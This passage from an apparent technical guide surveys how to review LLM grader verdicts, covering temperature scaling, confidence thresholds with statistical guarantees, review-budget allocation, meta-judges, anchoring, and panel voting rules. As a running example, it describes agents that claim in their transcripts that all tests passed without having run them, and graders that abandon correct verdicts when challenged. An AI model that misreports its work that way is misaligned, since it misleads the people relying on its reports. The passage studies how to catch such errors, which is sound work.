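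The order of the review list can depend on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose one verdict has a 30% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste one hour, while another has a 5% chance and a mistake would waste 20 hours. The expected losses are 0.3 hours and 1 hour, so reviewers should check the second verdict first even though the grader is more confident in it. Wrongly rejecting an agent's run may also do more or less harm than wrongly accepting it, so Gan and colleagues set one threshold for rejecting a run as a failure and another for accepting it as a success.

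### Temperature scaling

A team that wants to accept every verdict above 90% confidence needs that 90% to mean something. Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a grader's confidence. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, applied it to a model that grades short exam answers. For each possible grade g, the model gives a raw score z(g), which is the log-probability of the text that states this grade. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

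P(g) = exp(z(g)/T) / Σₕ exp(z(h)/T),

where the sum runs over all possible grades h. The grade with the highest probability is the verdict, and its probability is the confidence.

Suppose three grades have raw scores of −1, −2.5 and −4. At a temperature of T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the top grade has a confidence of 79%. With T = 2, this falls to 59%, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 95%. The top grade is the same in each case, so temperature scaling never corrects a label.

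To find T, Raikote and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 2.0 on answers that teachers had already graded, and kept the one that gave the lowest expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy). The error fell from 0.270 to 0.094 on exams from a data-mining course and from 0.097 to 0.046 on engineering answers, but only from 0.089 to 0.084 on school science answers. The best temperature for the data-mining exams was 0.337, which raises confidence, so the grader had been underconfident on those exams. The paper nevertheless presents the method as a way to reduce overconfidence.

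When a grader chooses between two labels, temperature scaling changes the confidences but not their order, so a team that always rechecks the 200 least confident verdicts will recheck the same 200 after scaling. With three or more labels, the order can change somewhat. Gan and colleagues prove a related result for thresholds with a statistical guarantee. If a grader's scores are too poorly ordered for any verdict to qualify, no rescaling that keeps the order will help, and the team needs a different signal or a different grader.

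A temperature fitted on earlier years' exams can also leave the grader overconfident on a new exam, as *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) found in a follow-up on the same data-mining course.

### Routing by a threshold

In threshold routing, the team accepts every verdict whose confidence is at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The original CHiL(L)Grader study tested this on three sets of student answers with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. It measured agreement with teachers by quadratic weighted kappa, aiming for at least 0.80. This version of kappa penalises large differences in grade more heavily.

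On the data-mining exams, after one round of corrections and retraining, the system accepted 35.1% of 131 answers and routed the rest to teachers. Kappa was 0.882 on the accepted answers and 0.535 on the routed ones, so the threshold did separate easy answers from hard ones, though only about 46 answers were accepted. On the engineering answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share accepted from about 90% to 44.6% and increased kappa from 0.672 to 0.840. On the school science answers, kappa peaked at 0.764, below the target. Raikote and colleagues simulated the teachers with existing grades and did not time anyone, so they measured labour saved only as the share of answers accepted.

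In the follow-up, CHiLLER routed 29 of 180 test answers (16.1%) to the teacher at a threshold of 0.5. These included 9 of the 12 answers on which the model's grade was wrong by two marks or more. Most of the smaller errors were not routed. The model's grade differed from the teacher's on 46 answers, and 27 of those were among the 151 accepted. At a threshold of 0.6, CHiLLER routed 53 answers, including 11 of the 12 with large errors.

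The teacher also saved less work than the 16.1% review rate implies, because Raikote and colleagues used the teacher's grades on 796 of the exam's 976 answers to train the model and set its temperature. Routing then spared the teacher 151 of the remaining 180 answers, or about 15% of the whole exam. A larger exam, or a model that needs less training, would save the teacher a larger share of the grading.

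*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) used variation across repeated grading runs to choose which answers a person should check. Three small OpenAI models graded every answer 20 times, and an answer went to a person if fewer than 70% of the runs gave the most common score. The answers came from a programming course in which 46 students answered 130 questions over five assignments. Up to four people graded each answer, and the most common human score was the reference label. The researchers chose the 70% threshold on the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

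| Grader | Estimated accuracy after human review | Human grading time saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78% | 42–59% |
| GPT-5 nano | 87% | 40–80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | 78–87% |
| The three models pooled | 93% | 26–58% |

The human graders' accuracy was between 91% and 95%, so only the pooled models matched them. Each single model often gave the same wrong score in nearly every run, so those answers never reached a person. Pooling the models exposed many of these errors, but people still had to spend 42% to 74% of the full grading time on the routed answers.

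Some of the pooled models' advantage must come from this extra human work. The study also simulated the review by inserting a score from one of the human graders whose scores had defined the reference labels, which favours whichever setup sends the most answers to review. The results are therefore good evidence that single models make stable errors, but weaker evidence that reviewing the answers on which models disagree finds more errors per answer reviewed.

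The same trade-off appeared with a stronger model. GPT-5's scores varied so little between runs that routing saved about 93% of the grading time. Of the final course grades, 87% fell within the range of the human graders' results. Pooling GPT-5 with two weaker models raised that share to 96% but cut the time saved to about 40%.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that worked on past verdicts may have done so by luck. *Trust or Escalate* introduced a widely used method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee. The team picks α, the highest error rate it will tolerate, and δ, the probability it will accept of exceeding that rate. An error is a disagreement with the human majority. People then label a calibration set, which had 500 items in the paper's main experiments.

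The procedure starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. It counts the n calibration verdicts that pass the threshold and the k errors among them. It then finds the highest error rate R that is still plausible, which is the solution of

P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) = δ.

If R is no higher than α, the procedure lowers the threshold a little and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

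Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At one threshold, 200 verdicts pass and 12 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and R is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. At the next, looser threshold, 260 verdicts pass and 20 are wrong. The observed error rate is only 7.7%, but R is about 10.3%, which is above 10%, so the procedure goes back to the stricter threshold.

Jung and colleagues combined this with a cascade, in which a cheap model judges first and passes its low-confidence items to a stronger one. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade accepted 55.7% of the verdicts. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, above the 90% minimum set by a δ of 10%. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdicts above 90% confidence covered 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of splits.

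The items the cascade left unjudged were also harder for people. In a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on these items, compared with 90% on the items it judged. A single reviewer may therefore be unable to settle some of the items sent for review.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the later items are independent draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a departure from this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the target was still met in over 90% of splits. The method also assumes that the error rate generally rises as the threshold falls. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the accepted verdicts as a group. With 90% agreement, 500 accepted verdicts can include 50 errors, which could all be on the same kind of item.

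Later work has relaxed the rule and found cases where the assumptions fail. *SCOPE* allows a threshold if α times the number of right accepted verdicts, minus (1 − α) times the number of wrong ones, is at least 1. In the example above, the 260 verdicts give 0.1 × 240 − 0.9 × 20 = 6, so the looser threshold passes. This guarantee is weaker because it keeps the error rate below α only on average over possible calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues' rule limits the chance that any one calibration set leads to a bad threshold.

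Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, studied graders that pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. With more options, high confidence became a less reliable sign of agreement with people. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter threshold gave lower agreement. When the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model judged summaries, this happened in 11% of pairs with 5 options and 30% with 20. They propose having the grader narrow the options to a shortlist, then accepting its choice only if the margin over the runner-up is large enough.

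Verdicts on the same task are not independent. Ten agents attempting the same booking task tend to succeed or fail together, so their transcripts carry much less information than ten unrelated ones. On one set of web tasks, Gan and colleagues found that the standard method would accept 98% of verdicts under a 20% error limit. When they resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit 17.5% of the time, rather than the guaranteed 5%.

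They replaced the binomial test with one that repeatedly resamples whole tasks, with all their transcripts, and checks how high the error rate goes. With a 10% limit on that rate, GPT-5.6 Sol could automatically reject 70.4% of runs on another set of web tasks, but none on the tool-use dialogues. Automatic acceptance of successful runs rarely passed the test, so the method mostly reduces the number of failed runs people have to read.

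Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of items left for people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the grader search the web for evidence on uncertain items before abstaining. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator for Jung and colleagues' cascade. With this estimator, the cascade met an 85% agreement target more reliably on four datasets.

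### Spending a budget of 200 reviews

Suppose a grader has produced 1,000 verdicts and the team can have people review only 200 of them. The table gives the true number of errors in each confidence band, though the team does not know these numbers.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 60% | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| 60–79% | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| 80–94% | 300 | 45 | 15% |
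| 95–100% | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 153 | 15.3% |

If the team spends its whole budget of 200 reviews on the least confident verdicts, reviewers read the two lowest confidence bands and catch 68 errors, assuming they make no mistakes themselves. They would catch about 31 by reviewing 200 verdicts chosen at random. However, 85 errors remain in the 800 verdicts accepted without review.

The team can't see this. If stated confidence averages 88% in the third band and 98% in the top one, the team would expect 36 + 10 = 46 errors among the accepted verdicts, about half the real number. The reviewers would find nothing to contradict that estimate, because they saw no verdict above 79% confidence.

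A team that reviews only low-confidence verdicts can miss a whole group of errors with the same cause. Suppose that 30 of the 40 errors in the highest-confidence band occur because the grader doesn't check for test output when an agent says it ran its tests. The team won't find these errors however many low-confidence verdicts it reviews. It has to use some of its reviews on a random sample of the verdicts it would otherwise accept unchecked.

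The next table compares ways to divide the budget. The last column gives the chance that reviewers see at least one of the 30 related errors.

| Least confident verdicts reviewed | Random checks of the rest | Errors caught, on average | Errors missed, on average | Chance of seeing the related errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 0 | 68 | 85 | 0% |
| 180 | 20 | 64 | 89 | 53% |
| 150 | 50 | 59 | 94 | 84% |
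| 115 | 85 | 53 | 100 | 95% |
| 0 | 200 | 31 | 122 | over 99% |

If the team moves 50 reviews to random checks, it catches about nine fewer errors at first but has an 84% chance of seeing the faulty pattern. A reviewer who recognises the pattern can search for other verdicts in which the agent claimed to have run tests. Correcting all 30 would raise the total from 59 to about 87, compared with 68 if the team chose reviews by confidence alone. This works only if the errors share a recognisable cause. If the 40 errors in the top band were unrelated, the random checks would catch fewer errors than the reviews they replaced.

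Random checks also let the team estimate the error rate among accepted verdicts. If 6 of 50 checks find an error, the estimate is 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. If the grader keeps working on similar material, the team can narrow this range by combining checks from several batches.

Temperature scaling could correct the confidences in this example by lowering the top band from 98% to 92%. The team would then expect about 40 errors in that band but still wouldn't know which verdicts were wrong. Fitting the temperature also requires human labels for confident verdicts. CHiL(L)Grader refits its temperature after each round on the answers it has accepted, which was possible in the study because every answer already had a teacher's grade. In a real exam, a teacher would have to grade some of the accepted answers to make this possible.

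## Asking a model to review a verdict

Once a team has chosen which verdicts to recheck, the cheapest reviewer is usually another call to a language model. Suppose a grader has flagged an agent's transcript for the reason "the agent says in message 40 that all tests passed, but it never ran them". A model can review this flag in several ways:

- The model that made the flag rereads the transcript, its verdict and its reason, then confirms or changes the verdict.
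- A different model, often a stronger one, does the same job.
- A reviewer judges the transcript without seeing the first verdict, and the team compares the two labels.
- A reviewer checks only whether the quoted evidence supports the reason. Message 40 is enough to confirm that the agent claimed the tests passed, but confirming that no tests ran requires every tool call in the transcript.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys research on "meta-judges", which are models that evaluate another judge's scores or reasons. The survey found little such research, and much of what exists uses meta-judges to train better graders rather than to correct individual labels.

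### Fixes and breaks

A reviewer turns some wrong verdicts into right ones and some right verdicts into wrong ones. If the first pass is right with probability a, and the review fixes a share c of the wrong verdicts and breaks a share b of the right ones, then

accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose the first pass gets 900 of 1,000 verdicts right, and the reviewer fixes 40 of the 100 errors. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 5% of the correct verdicts, it adds 45 new errors and accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If it wrongly changes only 2%, it adds 18 and accuracy rises to 92.2%.

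Suppose the first grader's verdicts are correct on a fraction a of items, and the reviewer makes a fraction b of the correct verdicts wrong and corrects a fraction c of the wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only if c/b is greater than a/(1 − a). This threshold rises with a, so the reviewer has to be more careful not to overturn correct verdicts when the first grader is more accurate.

| Accuracy of the first pass | Minimum ratio of c to b | Highest b that does no harm if c is 40% |
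|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 75% | 3 | 13.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

If a reviewer judges the items without seeing the first verdicts, and its labels replace them, accuracy after review is the reviewer's own accuracy. Replacing the labels therefore improves accuracy only if the reviewer is the better grader.

Measuring b requires the reviewer to look at verdicts that were right. In the original design of *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), an LLM judge reviewed only the answers that a strict scoring rule had marked wrong. Review cut one model's failures from 101 to 8, but a review that covers only failures can never lower a score, even if the reviewer is wrong every time. The design also gave no estimate of how often the judge would reject answers the rule had accepted. A later review of every item made it possible to estimate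 this.

### The same model rereading its verdict

Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models asked to review their own reasoning, without outside feedback, often made their answers worse. *MatSciBench* (2025) found the same with questions in materials science. Across five models that did not use extended reasoning, self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model had found a problem that didn't exist. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as the formula would suggest, since easy questions have more right answers that can be changed to wrong ones.

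Biskupski and Kleber had models review their own verdicts on 534 items from eight datasets. Six datasets covered undesired output, such as harmful advice, personal information and successful jailbreaks, and the other two covered the similarity of two statements and factual correctness. One person had labelled every item. Six models graded the items with each of three prompts: a basic one, one with detailed criteria, and one that added worked examples. Each model then received the original grading task and its own full answer. It had to return "correct" if it agreed with the verdict and found no errors, or "not_correct" with a revised verdict and explanation.

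Results got worse for nearly all of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Only two improved, both minimally, including Gemini 1.5 Flash with the detailed criteria. Two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, had the largest drops. Qwen produced more badly formatted answers on the datasets with the longest entries. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average F1 score fell by only 0.01. Biskupski and Kleber concluded that a second-level judge is ineffective. It also requires an extra call with a longer prompt.

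The stronger graders had little room to improve. GPT-4o's best first-pass F1 was 0.96, and its accuracy was probably similar because the labels were roughly balanced. At 96% accuracy, a reviewer that fixes 40% of the errors still lowers accuracy if it changes more than 1.7% of the right verdicts to wrong ones. A drop of 0.01 corresponds to only about five of the 534 items, few enough for one annotator's mistakes to matter. The study is therefore good evidence that self-review didn't help these models, but weak evidence that it harmed the larger ones. It doesn't report how many verdicts self-review corrected and how many it made wrong.

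These models date from 2024 or earlier. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) has the closest test on a newer model, but it covers reviews of code and documents, not verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under several conditions. Its F1 was 28.6% in a new session that contained only the piece, and 27.1% after a single review in the original conversation, which was not a significant difference. A repeated review in that conversation scored 21.7%. Song could not check the records of these same-model reviews against raw model output, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that asking newer models to look again is still unreliable.

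### A case where review helped

*Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) found that a second pass produced clearly better labels. One model extracted facts from contracts, such as the parties, effective date and governing law. A grading model then received the same text and list of fields, along with the extracted values. It returned a score for each field and, where it judged a value wrong, a corrected one. The test used a public set of contracts that legal experts had labelled.

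| | First extraction matches the experts | Corrected values match the experts | Corrected values match the first extraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All cases | 73.3% | 80.5% | 86.3% |
| Hard cases | 61.1% | 76.6% | 78.4% |

These figures set limits on b and c. The grading model changed 13.7% of all values, and accuracy rose by 7.2 points. Corrections therefore exceeded new errors by 7.2 points, and the two together made up at most 13.7% of all values. This means the model made at most 4.4% of the right values wrong and corrected between 27% and 39% of the wrong ones. On the hard cases, it made at most 5% of the right values wrong and corrected between 40% and 48% of the wrong ones.

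The difference from Biskupski and Kleber's result comes partly from the accuracy of the first pass. A reviewer that changes 4.4% of correct verdicts to wrong ones and corrects 39% of wrong verdicts raises accuracy from 73.3% to 80.5%. If the first pass had been 96% accurate, the same reviewer would have lowered accuracy to about 93%.

The tasks also differ in what the reviewer can check. A reviewer can check an extracted date against a passage in the contract, and Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a candidate value is easier than finding one from scratch. But a reviewer deciding whether an answer is "harmful" usually has only the same text and rubric as the first pass, with no source passage that would settle the question.

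Another possible explanation is that the grading model was simply better at extraction. Han and Jalagam don't name the model, and they didn't have it extract values without seeing the first attempt. In a separate test, they had the extraction system retry fields it had failed to fill, with the values it had already found included in the prompt. This raised F1 by only 0.01 with one model and 0.02 with another.

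### Stronger and different reviewers

Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, compared self-review with review by other models, using judgments of 350 answer pairs from JudgeBench, the benchmark Tian and colleagues used to measure overconfidence. Reviewers scored each judgment from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including accuracy, logical soundness and fairness, and the procedure kept only judgments with a weighted average above 4.5. Self-review instead used a simpler rubric with one overall score.

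| First judge | Reviewer | Right before review | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a long rubric | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both approving | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 50.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 50.3% | 67.8% |

The weak Llama judge barely improved when it reviewed its own verdicts, but improved a lot with a stronger reviewer. The form of the question also mattered. When Li and colleagues asked for only "correct" or "wrong", between 61.6% and 63.4% of the kept judgments were right for all four reviewers, hardly better than with no review.

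This procedure discards judgments without correcting them, and the paper doesn't report how many it discarded. If the two reviewers together kept half of GPT-4o-mini's judgments, about 46% of the discarded half would be right, so reversing them all would make only about 54% right. Filtering like this suits a team that is collecting training examples and doesn't need to keep them all, but a team that needs a label for every transcript would have to label the discarded ones another way.

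Two of the survey's other main papers are about training. In Wu and colleagues' Meta-Rewarding, one model answers questions, judges its answers and then judges those judgments, and the preferred judgments become training data. This raised the model's win rate on a benchmark of open-ended instructions from 22.9% to 39.4%, but the gains in agreement with human judgments shrank in later rounds. Trivedi and colleagues had a model write several reasoned judgments of each item and trained it to prefer the better ones. Both methods may produce a better grader, but neither paper shows that a meta-judge can correct the verdicts of a grader that is already trained. Silva and colleagues conclude that meta-judging mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth, because the models have similar biases.

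Using a different model reduces that problem to some extent. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain came from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Opus reviewing its own work. A different model also makes its own mistakes. About 7% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models were claims that some tool or feature did not exist, possibly because their training data did not cover it.

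A second model can repeat errors that the first grader made with confidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by Decider, a cheaper kind of grader, and had three LLM judges label the same items. The judges repeated the wrong label in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if errors were independent. As reviewers, they could have corrected at most 13% of these mistakes. The criterion's wording may have led every model to the same answer, while the reference label differed. In that case, the rubric or the label needs attention, and another reviewer won't help.

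Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. At the education company MagicSchool, a second model did not confirm 94% of reported failures, which could mean that the first grader raised many false alarms or that the second missed real failures. Netflix also uses a meta-judge, as part of a larger process that includes human corrections.

### Hiding the first verdict

LLM graders, like human reviewers, tend to give verdicts closer to an earlier one when they can see it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included an invented earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

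They also ran a test that resembles a real second pass. A small classifier had sorted 441 marketing messages into three compliance categories and was right on 219 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled the same messages again without seeing the classifier's labels, under three versions of the prompt. Combining the results for the originally right and wrong labels gives these rates:

| Prompt for GPT-4.1 | Wrong labels fixed | Right labels broken | Accuracy, from 49.7% before |
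|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 21.6% | 23.7% | 48.8% |
| With reasoning on each criterion | 36.9% | 32.0% | 52.4% |
| With a warning to disregard earlier scores | 29.7% | 25.6% | 51.9% |

So a much larger model was hardly better than the original classifier at applying this company's categories. Asking for more reasoning raised both the fix rate and the break rate, so a team that counted only the fixes would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

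GPT-4.1 fixed 11.3% of the classifier's errors when the standard prompt included the wrong label, compared with 21.6% without it. Kapetanovic and colleagues also inserted false labels for messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on those messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. They didn't test showing the reviewer a correct first label, which is the usual situation in a second pass. Seeing a correct label would presumably make the reviewer less likely to overturn it, just as seeing a wrong label made GPT-4.1 less likely to fix it.

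If showing the first verdict halves both b and c in the formula, the net change in accuracy also halves but keeps its sign. Anchoring then reduces both the benefit of a helpful reviewer and the damage from a harmful one. It also makes agreement less informative, because the reviewer may have agreed only because it saw the label. Leaving the label out of the prompt is simpler and safer than telling the model to ignore it, which doesn't work reliably. That warning removed the average loss of accuracy from false labels in the compliance test, but it didn't reduce the label's effect on the one scoring task where the researchers tried it.

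### Graders that give way when challenged

Some second passes are conversations in which a critic objects to a verdict and the grader replies. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) measured how the form of such a challenge affects the outcome. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers then showed each model a different answer, with reasoning, from another model. In one condition, a user presented that answer as an objection in the next turn of the conversation. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side in a new prompt and picked the more accurate one.

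A model's break rate b is the share of its right answers that it abandoned, and its fix rate c is the share of its wrong answers that it replaced with the challenger's answer.

| Model | b, objection | c, objection | b, side by side | c, side by side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 49.0% | 13.4% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 45.6% | 22.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 91.6% | 43.4% | 69.7% |
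| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 46.6% | 35.7% | 54.5% |

All of the eight models except GPT-4o-mini gave way more often to the objection. An objection without reasoning could be even more effective than an argument. When it was just "The answer should be C", the models changed an average of 75.7% of their right answers and 92.9% of their wrong ones.

The side-by-side comparison had the best balance, with c exceeding b by an average of 24.6 points. But the test conditions favored review, because the researchers had chosen questions that the models first answered correctly about half the time, and had paired every wrong answer with a correct challenger. If GPT-4.1's side-by-side rates held for a first pass that was 90% accurate, giving the reviewer a counterargument to every verdict would lower accuracy to about 82%, because the reviewer would overturn too many correct verdicts.

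*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in debates between graders. A judge compared two answers, a critic objected, and the judge could revise its verdict. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. On one set of answer pairs, a 32-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders for 77.2% of pairs before the debate, but only 62.1% after one round with GPT-4o-mini as critic. Further rounds recovered little of the loss. Meta-judges that read several independent judgments and picked one or wrote their own were more resistant to bias. The study measured consistency, so a judge that gave the same wrong verdict in both orders would still score well.

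### Checking the reason against the evidence

A narrower task should give a reviewer fewer chances to invent problems. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a test close to this form of review. Seven models checked answers that cited clauses from documents, some of which a newer version had replaced. The models saw both versions of the clause and a line from the official record giving its status. Even so, they each flagged between 2 and 37 of 42 correct answers. Many of the objections were unrelated to whether the clause was still valid, including 44 of the 55 raised by the model that flagged 37 answers.

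A simple program that looked up each clause in the same record flagged exactly those marked as replaced. If the evidence is a date, a status or an exact quotation, code can often check it without a second model. The program is only as accurate as the record, but it won't flag an answer for its style.

Asking a reviewer for more than a verdict can also increase false alarms. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study in which models reviewed computer programs. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the share of correct programs that the reviewers rejected by 5.4 percentage points, but the reviewers also produced many usable repairs. At the rates Farrag measured, reviewing 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, would yield about two extra false rejections and nine working fixes. That may be a good trade for a programmer,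 but a team that only wants correct labels has no use for the fixes.

The study also shows how wrong reference labels can inflate b. When reviewers had to explain and fix, they rejected 20.3% of programs labelled correct under the original scoring, but 5.9% of those labelled correct after rechecking. Before a team gives up on a reviewer for breaking too many right verdicts, someone should read a sample of those verdicts to check that they were right.

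OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is an earlier example of the same trade-off. It is a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code for the people grading that code. It caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with its critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

### When a second pass is worth running

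The evidence favours reviewing groups of verdicts that are often wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts with 153 errors, suppose a reviewer fixes 40% of wrong verdicts and breaks 5% of right ones at every level of confidence. Reviewing all 1,000 would fix about 61 and break about 42, a net gain of 19. Reviewing only the 200 least confident would fix 27 and break 7, a net gain of about 20 with a fifth as many reviews. In practice, the reviewer may do worse on those 200, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

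Flags for a rare fault are also good candidates for review. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, 495 of the 585 flags were wrong. A reviewer that removed 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones would leave 99 wrong flags and 81 right ones, which raises precision from 15% to 45%. It would also add nine missed faults to the ten that the grader had already missed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a missed fault is.

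The reviewer should have some advantage over the original grader. It might be a model that performs better on a human-labelled sample of the same task, or it might have information the original grader lacked, such as a source document or a program's output. It should work in a new session, with a neutral question, and without seeing the original verdict. When none of this is possible and the original grader is already accurate, the results so far suggest leaving the verdicts alone.

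A reviewer whose corrections would lower accuracy can still be useful if a person checks them before they are applied. The reviewer at the start of this section corrected 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts and made 45 correct ones wrong. If a person reads those 85 disagreements and decides each one correctly, accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, whereas applying the corrections automatically would lower it to 89.5%. Nearly half of the original verdicts the person reads are wrong, compared with one in ten in a random sample. This check misses the 60 errors on which both models agree.

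## Combining several verdicts on one item

A team can collect several verdicts on the same item and combine them by a fixed rule, instead of having a reviewer replace or question a verdict. These verdicts form a panel, whether they come from different models or from repeated runs of one model. The same three verdicts can produce a flag under one rule and a pass under another.

### Four voting rules

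Suppose a panel has k members and flags an item when at least m of them flag it. A majority vote sets m just above half of k. Unanimous fail sets m equal to k, so a single pass clears the item. Minority veto sets m low, so a few members can flag an item that most of them passed. If each member flags an item with probability p, and the members err independently, then

P(panel flags) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ,

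where the sum runs from j = m to j = k, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of k.

In the example of 10,000 agent transcripts, the grader flags 90% of the 100 faulty transcripts and 5% of the 9,900 clean ones. Suppose it reads each transcript three times, its runs err independently, and a transcript fails only if all three runs flag it (unanimous fail). The chance of failing a clean transcript drops to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so the number of clean transcripts wrongly flagged falls from 495 to about one. But the chance of catching a faulty transcript also drops, to 0.9³, or 73%, so the grader misses about 27 faulty transcripts instead of 10.

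| Rule | Flags needed | Sensitivity | False-flag rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One run | 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Minority veto | 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 14.3% | 100 | 1,412 | 7% |
| Majority vote | 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% | 97 | 72 | 58% |
| Unanimous fail | 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.0125% | 73 | 1 | 98% |

Failing an item only when every verdict is a fail reduces false flags but misses more faults. A minority veto, which fails an item even if only a few verdicts are fails, does the reverse. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, but only on items that the grader gets right more than half the time. If a single run is right 80% of the time on an item, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, but if a single run is right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 21.6% of the time.

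A panel can instead average its members' confidence. Each member scores how sure it is that the fault is present, say from 0 to 10, and the panel flags the item if the average reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5, scores of 10, 4 and 4 flag the item, although only one member would have flagged it alone. Scores of 6, 6 and 1 pass it, although two members would have flagged it. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more faults. The members need to use the scale in similar ways, since one that usually scores high will raise every average.

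Some researchers use "unanimous" to describe acceptance, which can be confusing. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had juries of one to six open models decide which AI-written database queries to accept without human review. A jury accepted a query only if every member called it correct, so any one member could reject it, which is a minority veto in the terms used here. Small juries of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still accepted many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were in the jury.

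Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, measured this trade-off on 1,000 proofs that human experts had graded. A panel of three cheap open models judged whether each proof should pass. In the table, precision is the share of the panel's passes that the experts also passed, and sensitivity is the share of the experts' passes that the panel also passed.

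| Rule | Precision | Sensitivity | Agreement with experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single model | 81.5% | 81.2% | 87.3% |
| Majority must pass the proof | 74.4% | 91.2% | 86.3% |
| All three must pass the proof | 85.5% | 77.7% | 87.9% |

Requiring three passes instead of two cut the bad proofs accepted from about 107 to 45, but also cut the good ones accepted from about 311 to 265. The differences in overall agreement are small enough to be noise. Grayzel predicted that the three-pass rule would agree best with the experts on 600 proofs kept out of the earlier analysis. On those proofs, it tied with the other panels in agreement but was still more precise.

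### When panel members share their errors

The three models' errors in Grayzel's data were also far from independent. All three accepted the same 45 bad proofs, but given each model's error rate, we would expect about 3 if their errors were independent.

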